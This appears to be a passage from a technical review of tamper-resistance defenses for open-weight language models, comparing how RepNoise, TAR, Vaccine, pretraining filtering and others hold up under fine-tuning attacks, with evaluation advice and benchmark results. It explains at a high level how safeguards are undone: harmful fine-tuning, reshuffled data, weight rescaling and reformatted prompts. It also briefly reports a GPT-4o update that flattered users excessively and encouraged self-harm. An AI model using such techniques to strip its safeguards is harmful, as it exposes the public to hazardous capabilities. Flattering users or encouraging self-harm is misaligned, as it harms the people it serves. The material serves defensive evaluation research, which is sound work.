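For images, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success rate against the number of steps. If doubling the steps still raises the success rate, the attack used too few. They argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the success rate of gradient-based attacks usually levels off within 100 to 1,000 steps.

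This works because PGD can't leave the ball. A fine-tuning attack has no such limit and may not level off until it has restored all the knowledge. The evaluator should therefore keep doubling the budget until accuracy stops rising or reaches that of the undefended model under the same attack. Zloczower and colleagues apply this check to defenses against harmful fine-tuning by measuring harmfulness and ability at 21 points in each attack.

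An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed eventually, so Carlini and colleagues advise reporting how large a perturbation it needed instead of how often it succeeded. For attacks on weights, their advice suggests reporting the smallest budget that restores a chosen share of the lost accuracy, such as half. If an evaluator runs out of compute before reaching that point, the result shows only that the safeguard withstood this attack up to the budget tested.

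A single attack of 8,000 steps, with checkpoints saved at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps, gives the same curve as separate attacks of each length, as long as the attack proceeds the same way whatever its planned length. It also uses about half the compute, since the separate attacks would take 15,500 steps in total. The amount of data should grow along with the number of steps. Otherwise, the curve may level off only because the attacker has repeated a small dataset many times and has nothing left to learn from it.

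### Report the worst run

Athalye and colleagues recommend choosing the best attack separately for each image and then averaging the results over images. Suppose one attack fools the network on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves the network with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves it with 0%.

Applying this rule unchanged to weights would overstate an attacker's success. If an evaluator attacked the model five times and counted a question as correct whenever any of the five attacked models got it right, models guessing at random among four options would score 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. A real attacker can't tell which of the five answers is right. The evaluator should therefore score each attacked model on the whole test and report the highest score.

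The mean over runs is misleading for a different reason. Suppose that an attack reaches 62% accuracy in 40% of runs and 27% in the rest, depending on the order of the data. The mean is

0.4 × 62% + 0.6 × 27% = 41%

This suggests that the safeguard blocks more than half of the recovery, but no run ends at 41%. An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best model. The chance that five tries all fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

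| Number of tries | Chance that at least one reaches 62% | Average accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 41% |
| 2 | 64% | 49% |
| 3 | 78% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 59% |
| 10 | 99% | 62% |

Five tries also take five times the compute, so the attack budget in the threat model should cover all of them together.

The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude from a few failures. If an attack works in only 10% of runs, five runs will all fail 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. Five failures in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above 45%. Carlini and colleagues mention ten or more random starting points as effective for images, where another start takes little compute, but with weights every new start is another training run. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks five times and, for one of the two defenses they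 tested, plotted the mean along with the lowest and highest scores, which is more informative than the mean or the range alone.

The highest score is also partly luck. On a test with 1,000 four-choice questions, a model that only guesses will typically score within about 1.4 points of 25%, and the best of 20 such models will score around 27.5%. Luck is far too small an effect to explain a jump from 27% to 62%. An evaluator can correct for it by testing the best model again on new questions.

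### Check for masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients. Each has a rough counterpart for weights:

| Sign in an image classifier | Counterpart in an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack works better than one with many steps | A short fine-tuning run restores more knowledge than a long one |
| An attack without gradients works better than one with gradients | Prompts or other gradient-free methods bring out knowledge that fine-tuning does not |
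| An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails | A very long run with plenty of data stays below the undefended model |
| A larger perturbation limit doesn't help the attacker | More steps and data don't help the attacker |
| Random perturbations fool the network where gradients fail | Random weight changes restore knowledge where fine-tuning fails |

These counterparts are weaker evidence than the originals. A long attack can damage the model, so a short attack may do better even when the gradients are sound. The evaluator can allow for this by measuring accuracy throughout the attack and using the highest value.

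Random search is also much less practical for weights than for inputs. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, each of which takes one pass through a small network. For weights, testing each perturbation means running a large language model on a whole set of test questions. A random direction among billions is also very unlikely to break the defense, so a failed search would be almost no evidence that the defense works.

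A few extra fine-tuning runs can reveal another sign of masking. If a safeguard holds with one data order or way of starting training but collapses with another, as TAR did, it probably depends on the optimizer failing. In the invented example, the gap between 27% and 62% would itself be a reason to suspect masking.

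## What happened when weight-space defenses were retested?

Qi and colleagues tested two published defenses for weights, RepNoise and TAR, in the way that had broken many image defenses. They attacked the models that the defenses' developers had released, repeated each attack five times, and stayed within the developers' stated threat models. Each defense resisted attack in some runs and failed in others. Two benchmarks from 2026 extended the testing to more models and defenses. In the larger one, at least one attack succeeded against every model.

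### RepNoise

Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise (Representation Noising) in 2024. The method aims to remove harmful information from a model altogether by training it until its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They also acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defense, so Qi and colleagues mostly used learning rates within the original paper's range.

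The developers' test code always presented the attacker's data in the same order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues used the same code, data and settings but shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. The developers' published results fell within the range of those runs, but at two of the learning rates, the most successful run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

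The training software also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used open-source trainer, the attack succeeded more consistently, and the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. The two programs differ in small ways, such as which tokens count toward the loss. The developers had therefore tested against a weaker attack than someone could run with ordinary tools.

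Tamirisa and colleagues also found little benefit from RepNoise when they compared it with TAR. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time against the RepNoise model and 72.5% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training. The two started from different Llama models, so the higher rate doesn't show that RepNoise made anything worse.

### TAR

To retest TAR, Qi and colleagues ran three attacks from the original paper against the second version of the biosecurity model, which scored about 25% before the attacks. The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those figures again fell within the range of the five runs. But each attack's most successful run raised accuracy above 60%, not far below the undefended model's 70% or so.

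The published numbers for both defenses were reproducible, but each was only one possible outcome of an attack whose results varied widely. The results varied less once Qi and colleagues used the standard trainer and controlled TAR's exploding gradients by stabilizing the start of training. The attack then largely restored the model's accuracy every time.

Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported one serious weakness themselves, since low-rank fine-tuning largely broke TAR. Their headline result gave this little weight, because it averaged over 28 attacks and only two of them used low-rank fine-tuning. Suppose that those two attacks raise accuracy to 70% and the other 26 leave it at 25%. The average is

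(2 × 70% + 26 × 25%) / 28 = 28.2%

This looks like a model that is still almost guessing, although an attacker who picks either of the two successful attacks recovers everything.

### Was the knowledge ever gone?

The usual WMDP test shows the model a question with four lettered options and compares the model's scores for A, B, C and D as the next token. In this format, the first version of the TAR biosecurity model appeared to be guessing. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama-3's normal chat format. The model wrote free text that often didn't start with a letter, so they had GPT-4o or human readers work out which option each answer matched. Accuracy rose above 45% without any change to the weights. Training had weakened the link between the knowledge and the answer letter more than it had removed the knowledge.

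Fine-tuning on harmless material also restored much of what the safeguards had suppressed. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. For the second TAR model, fine-tuning on text from the retain set largely restored accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Qi and colleagues argue that if the information had been gone, data that did not contain it could not have brought it back. Siddiqui and colleagues had seen similar recovery in image classifiers.

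This argument is more convincing for RepNoise, because 100 everyday examples can hardly teach a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions. For TAR, the argument holds only if the retain text contains no hazardous biology, and another of TAR's retain datasets turned out to contain some.

### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the prompt-format weakness to that dataset. Its instructions and answers were meant to preserve ordinary abilities, but they included a significant amount of material that the model was supposed to forget. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the dataset and trained new models with the same method and settings. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the chat format no longer raised the new model's accuracy, although this version was also worse at ordinary biology.

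Tamirisa and colleagues also confirmed that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data, and they fixed the bug that had hidden this. The first version of their paper reported that the safeguards resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version claims resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps.

They then repeated the comparison with other unlearning methods, including two simple baselines of their own. Max Entropy makes the model's predictions on hazardous text as uniform as possible, and Min Posterior lowers the probability of the hazardous text. The table gives average biosecurity accuracy after the attacks. The undefended model scores 70.5%.

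| Method | First version of the paper | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| LLMU | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Max Entropy | 60.1% | 65.8% |
| Min Posterior | 57.2% | 66.0% |

Every method looks weaker in the revised tests, but TAR's lead over the next best method stayed at about 26 points. The correction therefore undermined the claim about how long TAR's protection lasts but left intact the claim that TAR resists ordinary fine-tuning better than earlier methods.

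The two groups' results are also compatible. Qi and colleagues' attacks ran for 1,000 steps, twice as long as most attacks in the revised evaluation, so their success doesn't refute a claim limited to 500 steps. It also doesn't show how much of the resistance up to 500 steps depends on the attacker using an unstable setup.

Developers have also overstated how much fine-tuning defenses other than TAR can resist. *TamperBench* cites a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defenses last several hundred when other researchers test them.

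### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

*TamperBench* tests 21 language models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, some undefended and some with a published defense. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model, and the other alters the model's internal activations while it runs. The benchmark covers refusals rather than unlearning. An automated grader scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, and an answer must be compliant, specific and convincing to score high.

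For each pairing of attack and model, the benchmark tries 40 combinations of attack settings instead of using fixed ones. It reports the most harmful result among those that reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search can select models that comply with every request but can't give useful answers. The accuracy of one defended model, Llama-3-8B-ReFAT, fell from 40% to 0% on MMLU-Pro when the search ran without it.

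The limit is approximate because the benchmark uses only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. At 40% accuracy, the standard error is about four percentage points, so some selected models may have lost more ability than the limit allows.

For every model, at least one attack reached a harmfulness score above 0.68. The defenses differed more in their average scores across malicious attacks. According to one of the benchmark's two graders, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.76. A defense based on contrastive representation learning, which trains a model to keep its activations on harmful and harmless requests apart, averaged 0.70. TAR averaged 0.41, but it had already cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than half before any attack.

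An early version of *TamperBench* ranked the defenses differently. It described the contrastive method, which it called Triplet, as possibly the best at combining resistance with preserved ability. In that version, the method lowered average harmfulness by 0.25 but worst-case harmfulness by only 0.01. Such a defense might force an attacker to try more approaches without stopping one who tries them all. The later figure of 0.70 implies an average benefit of only 0.06, so the ranking is not yet settled.

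The choice of model can matter as much as the defense. The same grader gave the undefended chat version of Qwen3-4B an average harmfulness score of 0.62 after tampering, lower than the score for the Llama model with the contrastive defense. Additional training after pretraining lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B but raised it from 0.70 to 0.78 for the 3-billion-weight Llama model. The Llama chat versions refused about as often as the base versions but gave better answers to harmful requests. A low score can therefore reflect a less capable model rather than a stronger safeguard.

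Retesting can also be unfair to a defense. *TamperBench* had to reimplement some methods, including CTRL, which rewrites training data to make it safer, and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine. Either one cut the Llama-3 models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 40% to about 8%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's data mix did similar damage. The researchers concluded that the data or training settings might be at fault rather than the method. Testing a model released by the defense's developers, as Qi and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

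### Measuring the whole attack

A score taken only at the end of an attack can't distinguish a safeguard that fails at once from one that fails near the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure safety and ability every 100 steps of a 500-step attack and combine them in what they call the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

Safety is the model's error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. T is the length of the attack. The published scores are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack rather than totals.

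Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and each one's safety falls from 0.75 to 0.30 when its safeguard fails. If the safeguard fails at step 400, the average score is

(400 × 0.6 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.6 × 0.30) / 500 = 0.40

If the model fails at step 50, its score is 0.21. A test at step 500 would rate the two models the same. Multiplying at each step also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one step and capable at another.

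Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models. Three were versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defense: latent adversarial training (LAT), TAR, or Representation Rerouting, which turns the model's activations on harmful inputs away from their original direction.

| Model | Defense | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
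| Llama 3 8B | Representation Rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

TAR came last of the eleven because it had lost most of its ability. Its average safety was 0.917, equivalent to 8% accuracy on questions where guessing scores 25%. A model that had only forgotten the biology would have a safety of about 0.75. Most likely, the TAR model often failed to give a valid answer and the test counted this as safe. Its average capability, 0.144, was also lower than guessing would usually give.

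LAT's lead over the undefended model is too small to mean much. Changing only the training batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that lead. The undefended model was also Llama 3.1, while the defenses started from Llama 3.

Phi-3-Mini has the top score, although it has no tampering defense. The integral increases with general ability, and it counts biology a model never learned the same as biology a safeguard suppresses. It is therefore more useful for comparing a defended model with its undefended counterpart than for ranking unrelated models.

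### Tampering as a test for other safeguards

Weight attacks can also be useful for testing models that nobody plans to release. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues point out that testing with prompts shows only the harmful behavior that those prompts bring out. An evaluator who can also change the weights or activations may find abilities that the prompts missed. In their experiments, the success of tampering attacks helped predict the success of held-out prompt attacks, and usually gave a cautious estimate of it. Attacks on weights can therefore help assess robustness to inputs, which reverses the usual relationship between the two fields.

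*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that methods without fine-tuning can also weaken safeguarded models. Qi and colleagues left such methods out because the developers of RepNoise and TAR had claimed resistance only to fine-tuning. A developer who has tested a safeguard only against fine-tuning should claim only that it resists fine-tuning.

### How closely does this follow the history of image defenses?

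In both fields, developers tested their defenses against attacks that were too weak, and other researchers then broke the defenses with standard tools and small changes. Qi and colleagues make the same comparison. Nicholas Carlini worked on their paper and on several studies that broke image defenses.

Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the 13 image defenses they broke had added no robustness at all. TAR fared better. It kept a large advantage over other unlearning methods in its developers' corrected tests, and it had the lowest average harmfulness of the three Llama versions compared above. But the claim that it lasts for thousands of steps did not hold up, and the model lost much of its usefulness.

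There is also much less evidence about weight-space defenses than about input defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defenses, and Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models, while Qi and colleagues examined two weight-space defenses in depth. Two failures are too few to establish how often such defenses fail, though they can show that the developers' tests were unreliable.

The amount of computation required probably explains part of the difference. *TamperBench*'s search amounts to 21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560 trials, nearly all of them separate fine-tuning runs. To limit computation, *TamperBench* measured ability with only 140 questions, while *TamperTest* used 100 per test. Neither benchmark tested models with more than 8 billion weights.

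Limited computing power is a weaker explanation for the lack of retests of individual small models. Qi and colleagues' 15 basic runs against TAR took a total of 15,000 training steps, less than a third of the 48,000 attack steps in TAR's own training. A university group can run that many steps on a model with 8 billion weights. Each step takes far more computing power on a model a hundred times larger, so fewer groups could repeat the test even once.

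Retests of open weights also need to happen earlier. Researchers could attack RepNoise and TAR because both teams had published their defended models, and these were research models whose failure did little harm. If a developer relied on such a defense to release a dangerous model, outside testers would need access to the weights before the public got them, because nobody can recall the copies after release.

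## What limits an attacker who owns the weights?

Since nobody can recall released weights, a developer has to decide before release which attacks a safeguard should withstand. For image classifiers, developers make this decision by choosing a single number, ε, the radius of the perturbation ball. Weights have no natural counterpart to ε. The main substitutes are the resources an attack requires and the damage it does to the model. A developer can also increase the resources required by keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start.

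### Why weights have no perturbation ball

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. The classifier would then be right to answer "gibbon", so this would not be an attack. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that the correct label stays the same, so any change in the classifier's answer inside the ball is an error. Robustness inside the ball is hard to achieve, but a perfect classifier would achieve it, so the goal is consistent.

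No model could achieve the same goal for weights, because the attacker doesn't need the altered weights to resemble the released ones. The altered model only has to have the restricted knowledge or behavior and still be useful. Weights like that usually exist already. If the developer started from an unprotected model with the same architecture, the change δ that restores that model's weights defeats any safeguard, so the defender can only make δ hard to find.

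Fine-tuning can also add information. An attack on an image exploits what the classifier has already learned, but someone who fine-tunes a model on millions of words of virology can teach it virology it had not learned before.

Choosing a radius anyway would not help much, because the distance the weights move is a poor guide to the damage done. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the roughly 7 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight left the model's safety score unchanged in more than 90% of random directions. Noise of that size moves the weights a distance of about 840. Yet ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples broke the model's refusals and left its other abilities intact. At the learning rate assumed earlier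 for Adam, ten steps move the weights a distance of about 8 at most.

The defender also cannot revise the protections in weights it has already released. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall those copies.

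### Fifteen defenses, four models of the attacker

An attacker who owns the weights has no natural limit, so every defender has to assume one. Zloczower and colleagues examined the assumptions behind fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning, twelve of them published since 2025. A successful attack has to make the model harmful and keep it capable, so a defense can try to prevent either. Zloczower and colleagues call a defense anchoring if it tries to keep the model from learning harmful behavior, and self-destruction if it lets the model learn that behavior but tries to ruin its general ability in the process.

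The fifteen methods use only four kinds of training loss, each combined with an ordinary loss that keeps the released model safe and useful. One method uses two of the four kinds, so the table counts it twice.

| What the defender trains for | Methods | Examples | Where the protection can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behavior under the worst change to weights or activations within a limit | 6 | Vaccine, SAM unlearning, VAA | The attack moves the model past the limit |
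| Scrambled activations on harmful text | 2 | RepNoise | Fine-tuning forms new representations |
| A desired result after a simulated attack | 6 | TAR, MLAC, Booster, CTRAP | The real attack is longer or different |
| A link between learning harmful behavior and losing ability | 2 | SEAM and SDD, both self-destruction methods | Fine-tuning breaks the link |

VAA runs a trial attack to find which safety examples the model forgets most easily. It then emphasizes those examples while training the model to withstand small changes to its weights.

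The methods that simulate an attack all minimize a loss of the form

L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

where L_align is the ordinary loss, θ′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack, and R is low when the attacked model behaves as the defender wants. In TAR, R is low when the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge or still refuses. CTRAP simulates a single harmful step, and its R is low when the resulting model responds to ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. The same formula therefore covers both anchoring and self-destruction.

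### What happens when the attack continues?

Zloczower and colleagues expected all these protections to weaken as an attack moved the model beyond what the defender had assumed. To test this, they applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests and answers for three epochs at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

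At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness from 0 to 1, using 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the attack data. They measured ability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions. They call the resulting plots cost curves because the plots show how much harmfulness an attacker gains from each increment of training.

In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than it was at release. The increase averaged 0.372 but ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so in some runs the attacker gained very little. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended one, at 0.515 to 0.527 compared with 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same part of training as in the undefended model, so the defenses often didn't delay the attacker much either.

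The table shows how much the outcomes varied at the highest learning rate.

| Model and defense | Harmfulness | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

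The attack made Llama-2 defended with Vaccine both more harmful and more capable, but after the attack on Qwen3 defended with VAA, the model did about as well as guessing on four-choice questions.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, keeping harmfulness low at all three learning rates. But the defense had already cut the model's accuracy by more than a third, from an undefended ability score of 0.664, before any attack. As with TAR, some of the resistance may come from damage to the model's general ability.

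The experiment was limited to one dataset, one training objective, and one random seed per run, and its 72 runs came from only 24 defended models. Because the attack was not tailored to any defense and stronger attacks exist, the failures are more convincing and VAA's success is less so. VAA might also fail if the attack ran for more than three epochs.

Zloczower and colleagues tested no method that scrambles harmful representations, such as RepNoise. They also had to adapt SAM unlearning from biology knowledge to refusals. They had already used the 600 ability questions to help choose the settings for four of the defenses, so those ability scores may be somewhat too high. The early checkpoints don't show how little training an attacker needs, because the learning rate was still rising on a schedule set for the full run.

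### What does it cost to break a safeguard?

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make the attack burdensome enough. The safe ratings mentioned earlier are based on the same idea. A safeguard could be rated by the steps, tokens, compute or money needed to undo it, but researchers have not agreed on one measure.

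*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend before finding a jailbreak technique that works on a chosen share of harmful requests. The estimate covers attacks through prompts rather than fine-tuning. It accounts for how different the successful techniques are, because a model with ten independent weaknesses is cheaper to break than one with a single weakness that appears in ten versions.

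In the simplest estimate for fine-tuning, each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, so an attacker expects to spend c/p to get one success. If a run costs $100 and works 40% of the time, the attacker would spend $250 on average.

The estimate should use the attack that takes the least compute of those the evaluator can find, because the amount can depend heavily on the attacker's settings. Rosati and colleagues attacked a range of earlier defenses at five learning rates and counted the training steps until accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions passed 60%. The TAR model passed 60% after about 66 steps at the two highest rates, but was still at 31% after 510 steps at the lowest rate.

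Even a safeguard that withstands thousands of steps may be cheap to break. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A safeguard also differs from a safe in that only the first attacker has to break it. A burglar has to open each safe separately, but one person who removes a model's safeguard can post the modified model for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models tuned to disable safeguards are already in circulation.

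Making tampering harder also stops helping once it is easier for the attacker to train or adapt a different model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) sets this option aside by assuming an attacker with one GPU and about 100 harmful examples.

### Can the attacker pay in lost ability?

Self-destruction methods try to make a model less useful if an attacker tampers with it. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which introduces SEAM, credits the idea to Peter Henderson and colleagues, who developed MLAC.

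SEAM works on two gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_c the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. A small attack step of size s lowers the harmful loss and changes the ordinary loss by about

−s · (g_h · g_c)

SEAM trains the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses to point in opposite directions. Their dot product, g_h · g_c, is then negative, so the ordinary loss rises as the harmful loss falls. But this calculation holds only near the released weights. As the attack continues, both gradients change and may stop pointing in opposite directions.

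SDD (Self-Degraded Defense) trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. Harmful fine-tuning then has to undo this behavior, which is supposed to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. *SDD* (2025) reports the pattern a developer would want, in which general ability fell significantly after harmful fine-tuning but hardly changed after harmless fine-tuning.

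The longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues suggest that an attacker can lose little of the model's ability. On Zephyr with CTRAP, the attack lowered accuracy by about seven points and produced a model almost as harmful as the attacked Llama models. The attack used only harmful answers. Adding ordinary text might have preserved more of the model's ability, but the researchers did not test this.

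Requiring the tampered model to keep a minimum level of ability is the closest counterpart to ε. This constrains the result of the attack, much as an altered image has to keep its correct label. But it can't replace an attack budget, because the original unprotected model also meets the requirement.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can try never to teach a model hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which were about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in the final phase. A weaker version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents to the final phase. Filtering took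 less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models with safeguards added after training, an improvement that O'Brien and colleagues put at more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that redirects a model's activations on harmful text, but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

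O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, so a model can do much better than guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore kept only the questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and added a second test that scored each answer separately.

Filtering has clear limits as a safeguard:

- The filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with such a passage.
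- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests.
- The models were small, had no training as chatbots and scored only about 50% on WMDP's biosecurity questions without filtering. According to Casper and colleagues, another team found filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss.

The attack also takes little compute. It ran for about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. If so, filtering shifts the attacker's main expense from compute to expertise. But nobody has measured how much effort it takes to assemble data that would teach a filtered model something dangerous.

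Later tests cast doubt on how long the resistance lasts. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, the strongly filtered model started at 41% on the biosecurity questions and passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate. That was longer than TAR lasted but far short of 10,000 steps. The attack data differed from those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

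Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Language models contain pairs of weight matrices, called queries and keys, that affect the output only through their product, so multiplying the queries by α and dividing the keys by α leaves every answer unchanged. But it changes how the model learns, because gradient descent steps, measured in the original weights, become α² times smaller for the queries and α² times larger for the keys.

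They attacked the strongly filtered and unfiltered models for 293 steps, with and without this rescaling.

| Model | Accuracy on the attack's training data | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling erased the filtered model's advantage on the training data and more than half of it on the held-out questions, which test knowledge better. It also made the unfiltered model look about as resistant as the filtered one. The researchers say at one point that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was simply an artifact of how the weights were scaled, but elsewhere they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget. The broader claim is too strong for the evidence, because they did only three short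 runs per model and did not repeat the 10,000-step attack.

### Can anyone prove that a safeguard will hold?

For images, randomized smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation within a certain radius changes the classifier's answer. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem gives the radius. In the experiments of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the share of images with a guaranteed correct answer fell gradually as the radius grew and then dropped to zero.

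Chen, Wei and colleagues apply the same theorem to weights. Let p be a model's average safety score when the defender adds noise with standard deviation σ to its weights. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance d, the new average score under noise is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This holds for every fine-tuning attack, whatever its data or optimizer.

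The guarantee covers only tiny distances. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers established a score of at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.003, so the guarantee falls to 0.5 at a distance of 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. The single Adam step estimated earlier covers 0.84, more than 200 times as far. To guarantee a score of 0.5 after that step, the model would have to score at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.66, which is dozens of times the size of a typical weight.

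The guarantee also applies only to a model that runs with noise in its weights, and a larger radius would not change that. A company that runs its own classifier can make sure the noise is there, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. The approach is more promising against accidental damage. When Chen, Wei and colleagues trained a small model with noise in its weights, it lost less of its earlier ability during ordinary fine-tuning.

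Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that an attacker may need only a few training steps to restore a model's answers to hazardous questions, even if its output reveals nothing about them. In their example, the model computes Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a set of useful features of the question x. Setting W to zero gives every question the same output, which therefore reveals nothing about the answers. But the features remain, and in one version of the example a single gradient step reconnects them to the answers. The example is artificial, but it rules out any guarantee of tamper resistance that depends only on what the output reveals at release.

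Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, instead bound how fast an attack can progress. Let L be the attacker's loss, L* its minimum, and κ the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. After t steps of gradient descent with a small enough step size,

L(θₜ) − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · (L(θ₀) − L*) − G

where G grows with the size of the gradients along the attack's path. If κ is 1,000 and G is negligible, at least 61% of the gap remains after 500 steps. A large κ alone is not enough, since large gradients can make G cancel the first term. Nguyen and colleagues therefore train the model to have both uneven curvature and small gradients on harmful data.

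The bound requires the loss to curve upward in every direction, like a bowl, but a language model's loss doesn't. It also covers only plain gradient descent, while Adam largely compensates for small gradients. And G depends on weights the attacker hasn't reached yet, so the defender can't calculate the bound before release. The theory helps explain why some defenses slow an attack, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will resist one.

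Rosati and colleagues' theorem on convergence rates implies a limit on defenses that work by slowing the optimizer. Suppose the defender alters the network so that the largest factor by which any layer stretches its input is M. An attacker who makes the network k times as deep can reduce this factor to M^(1/k), so tripling the depth reduces a factor of a million to 100. In an experiment on a small model, the attacker needed about four times as many weights to undo the defense when the defender had multiplied the stretching by 100,000, and about ten times as many when the defender had multiplied it by 10 million. Making the defense a hundred times stronger therefore made the attacker's model only two and a half times larger. The defense also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

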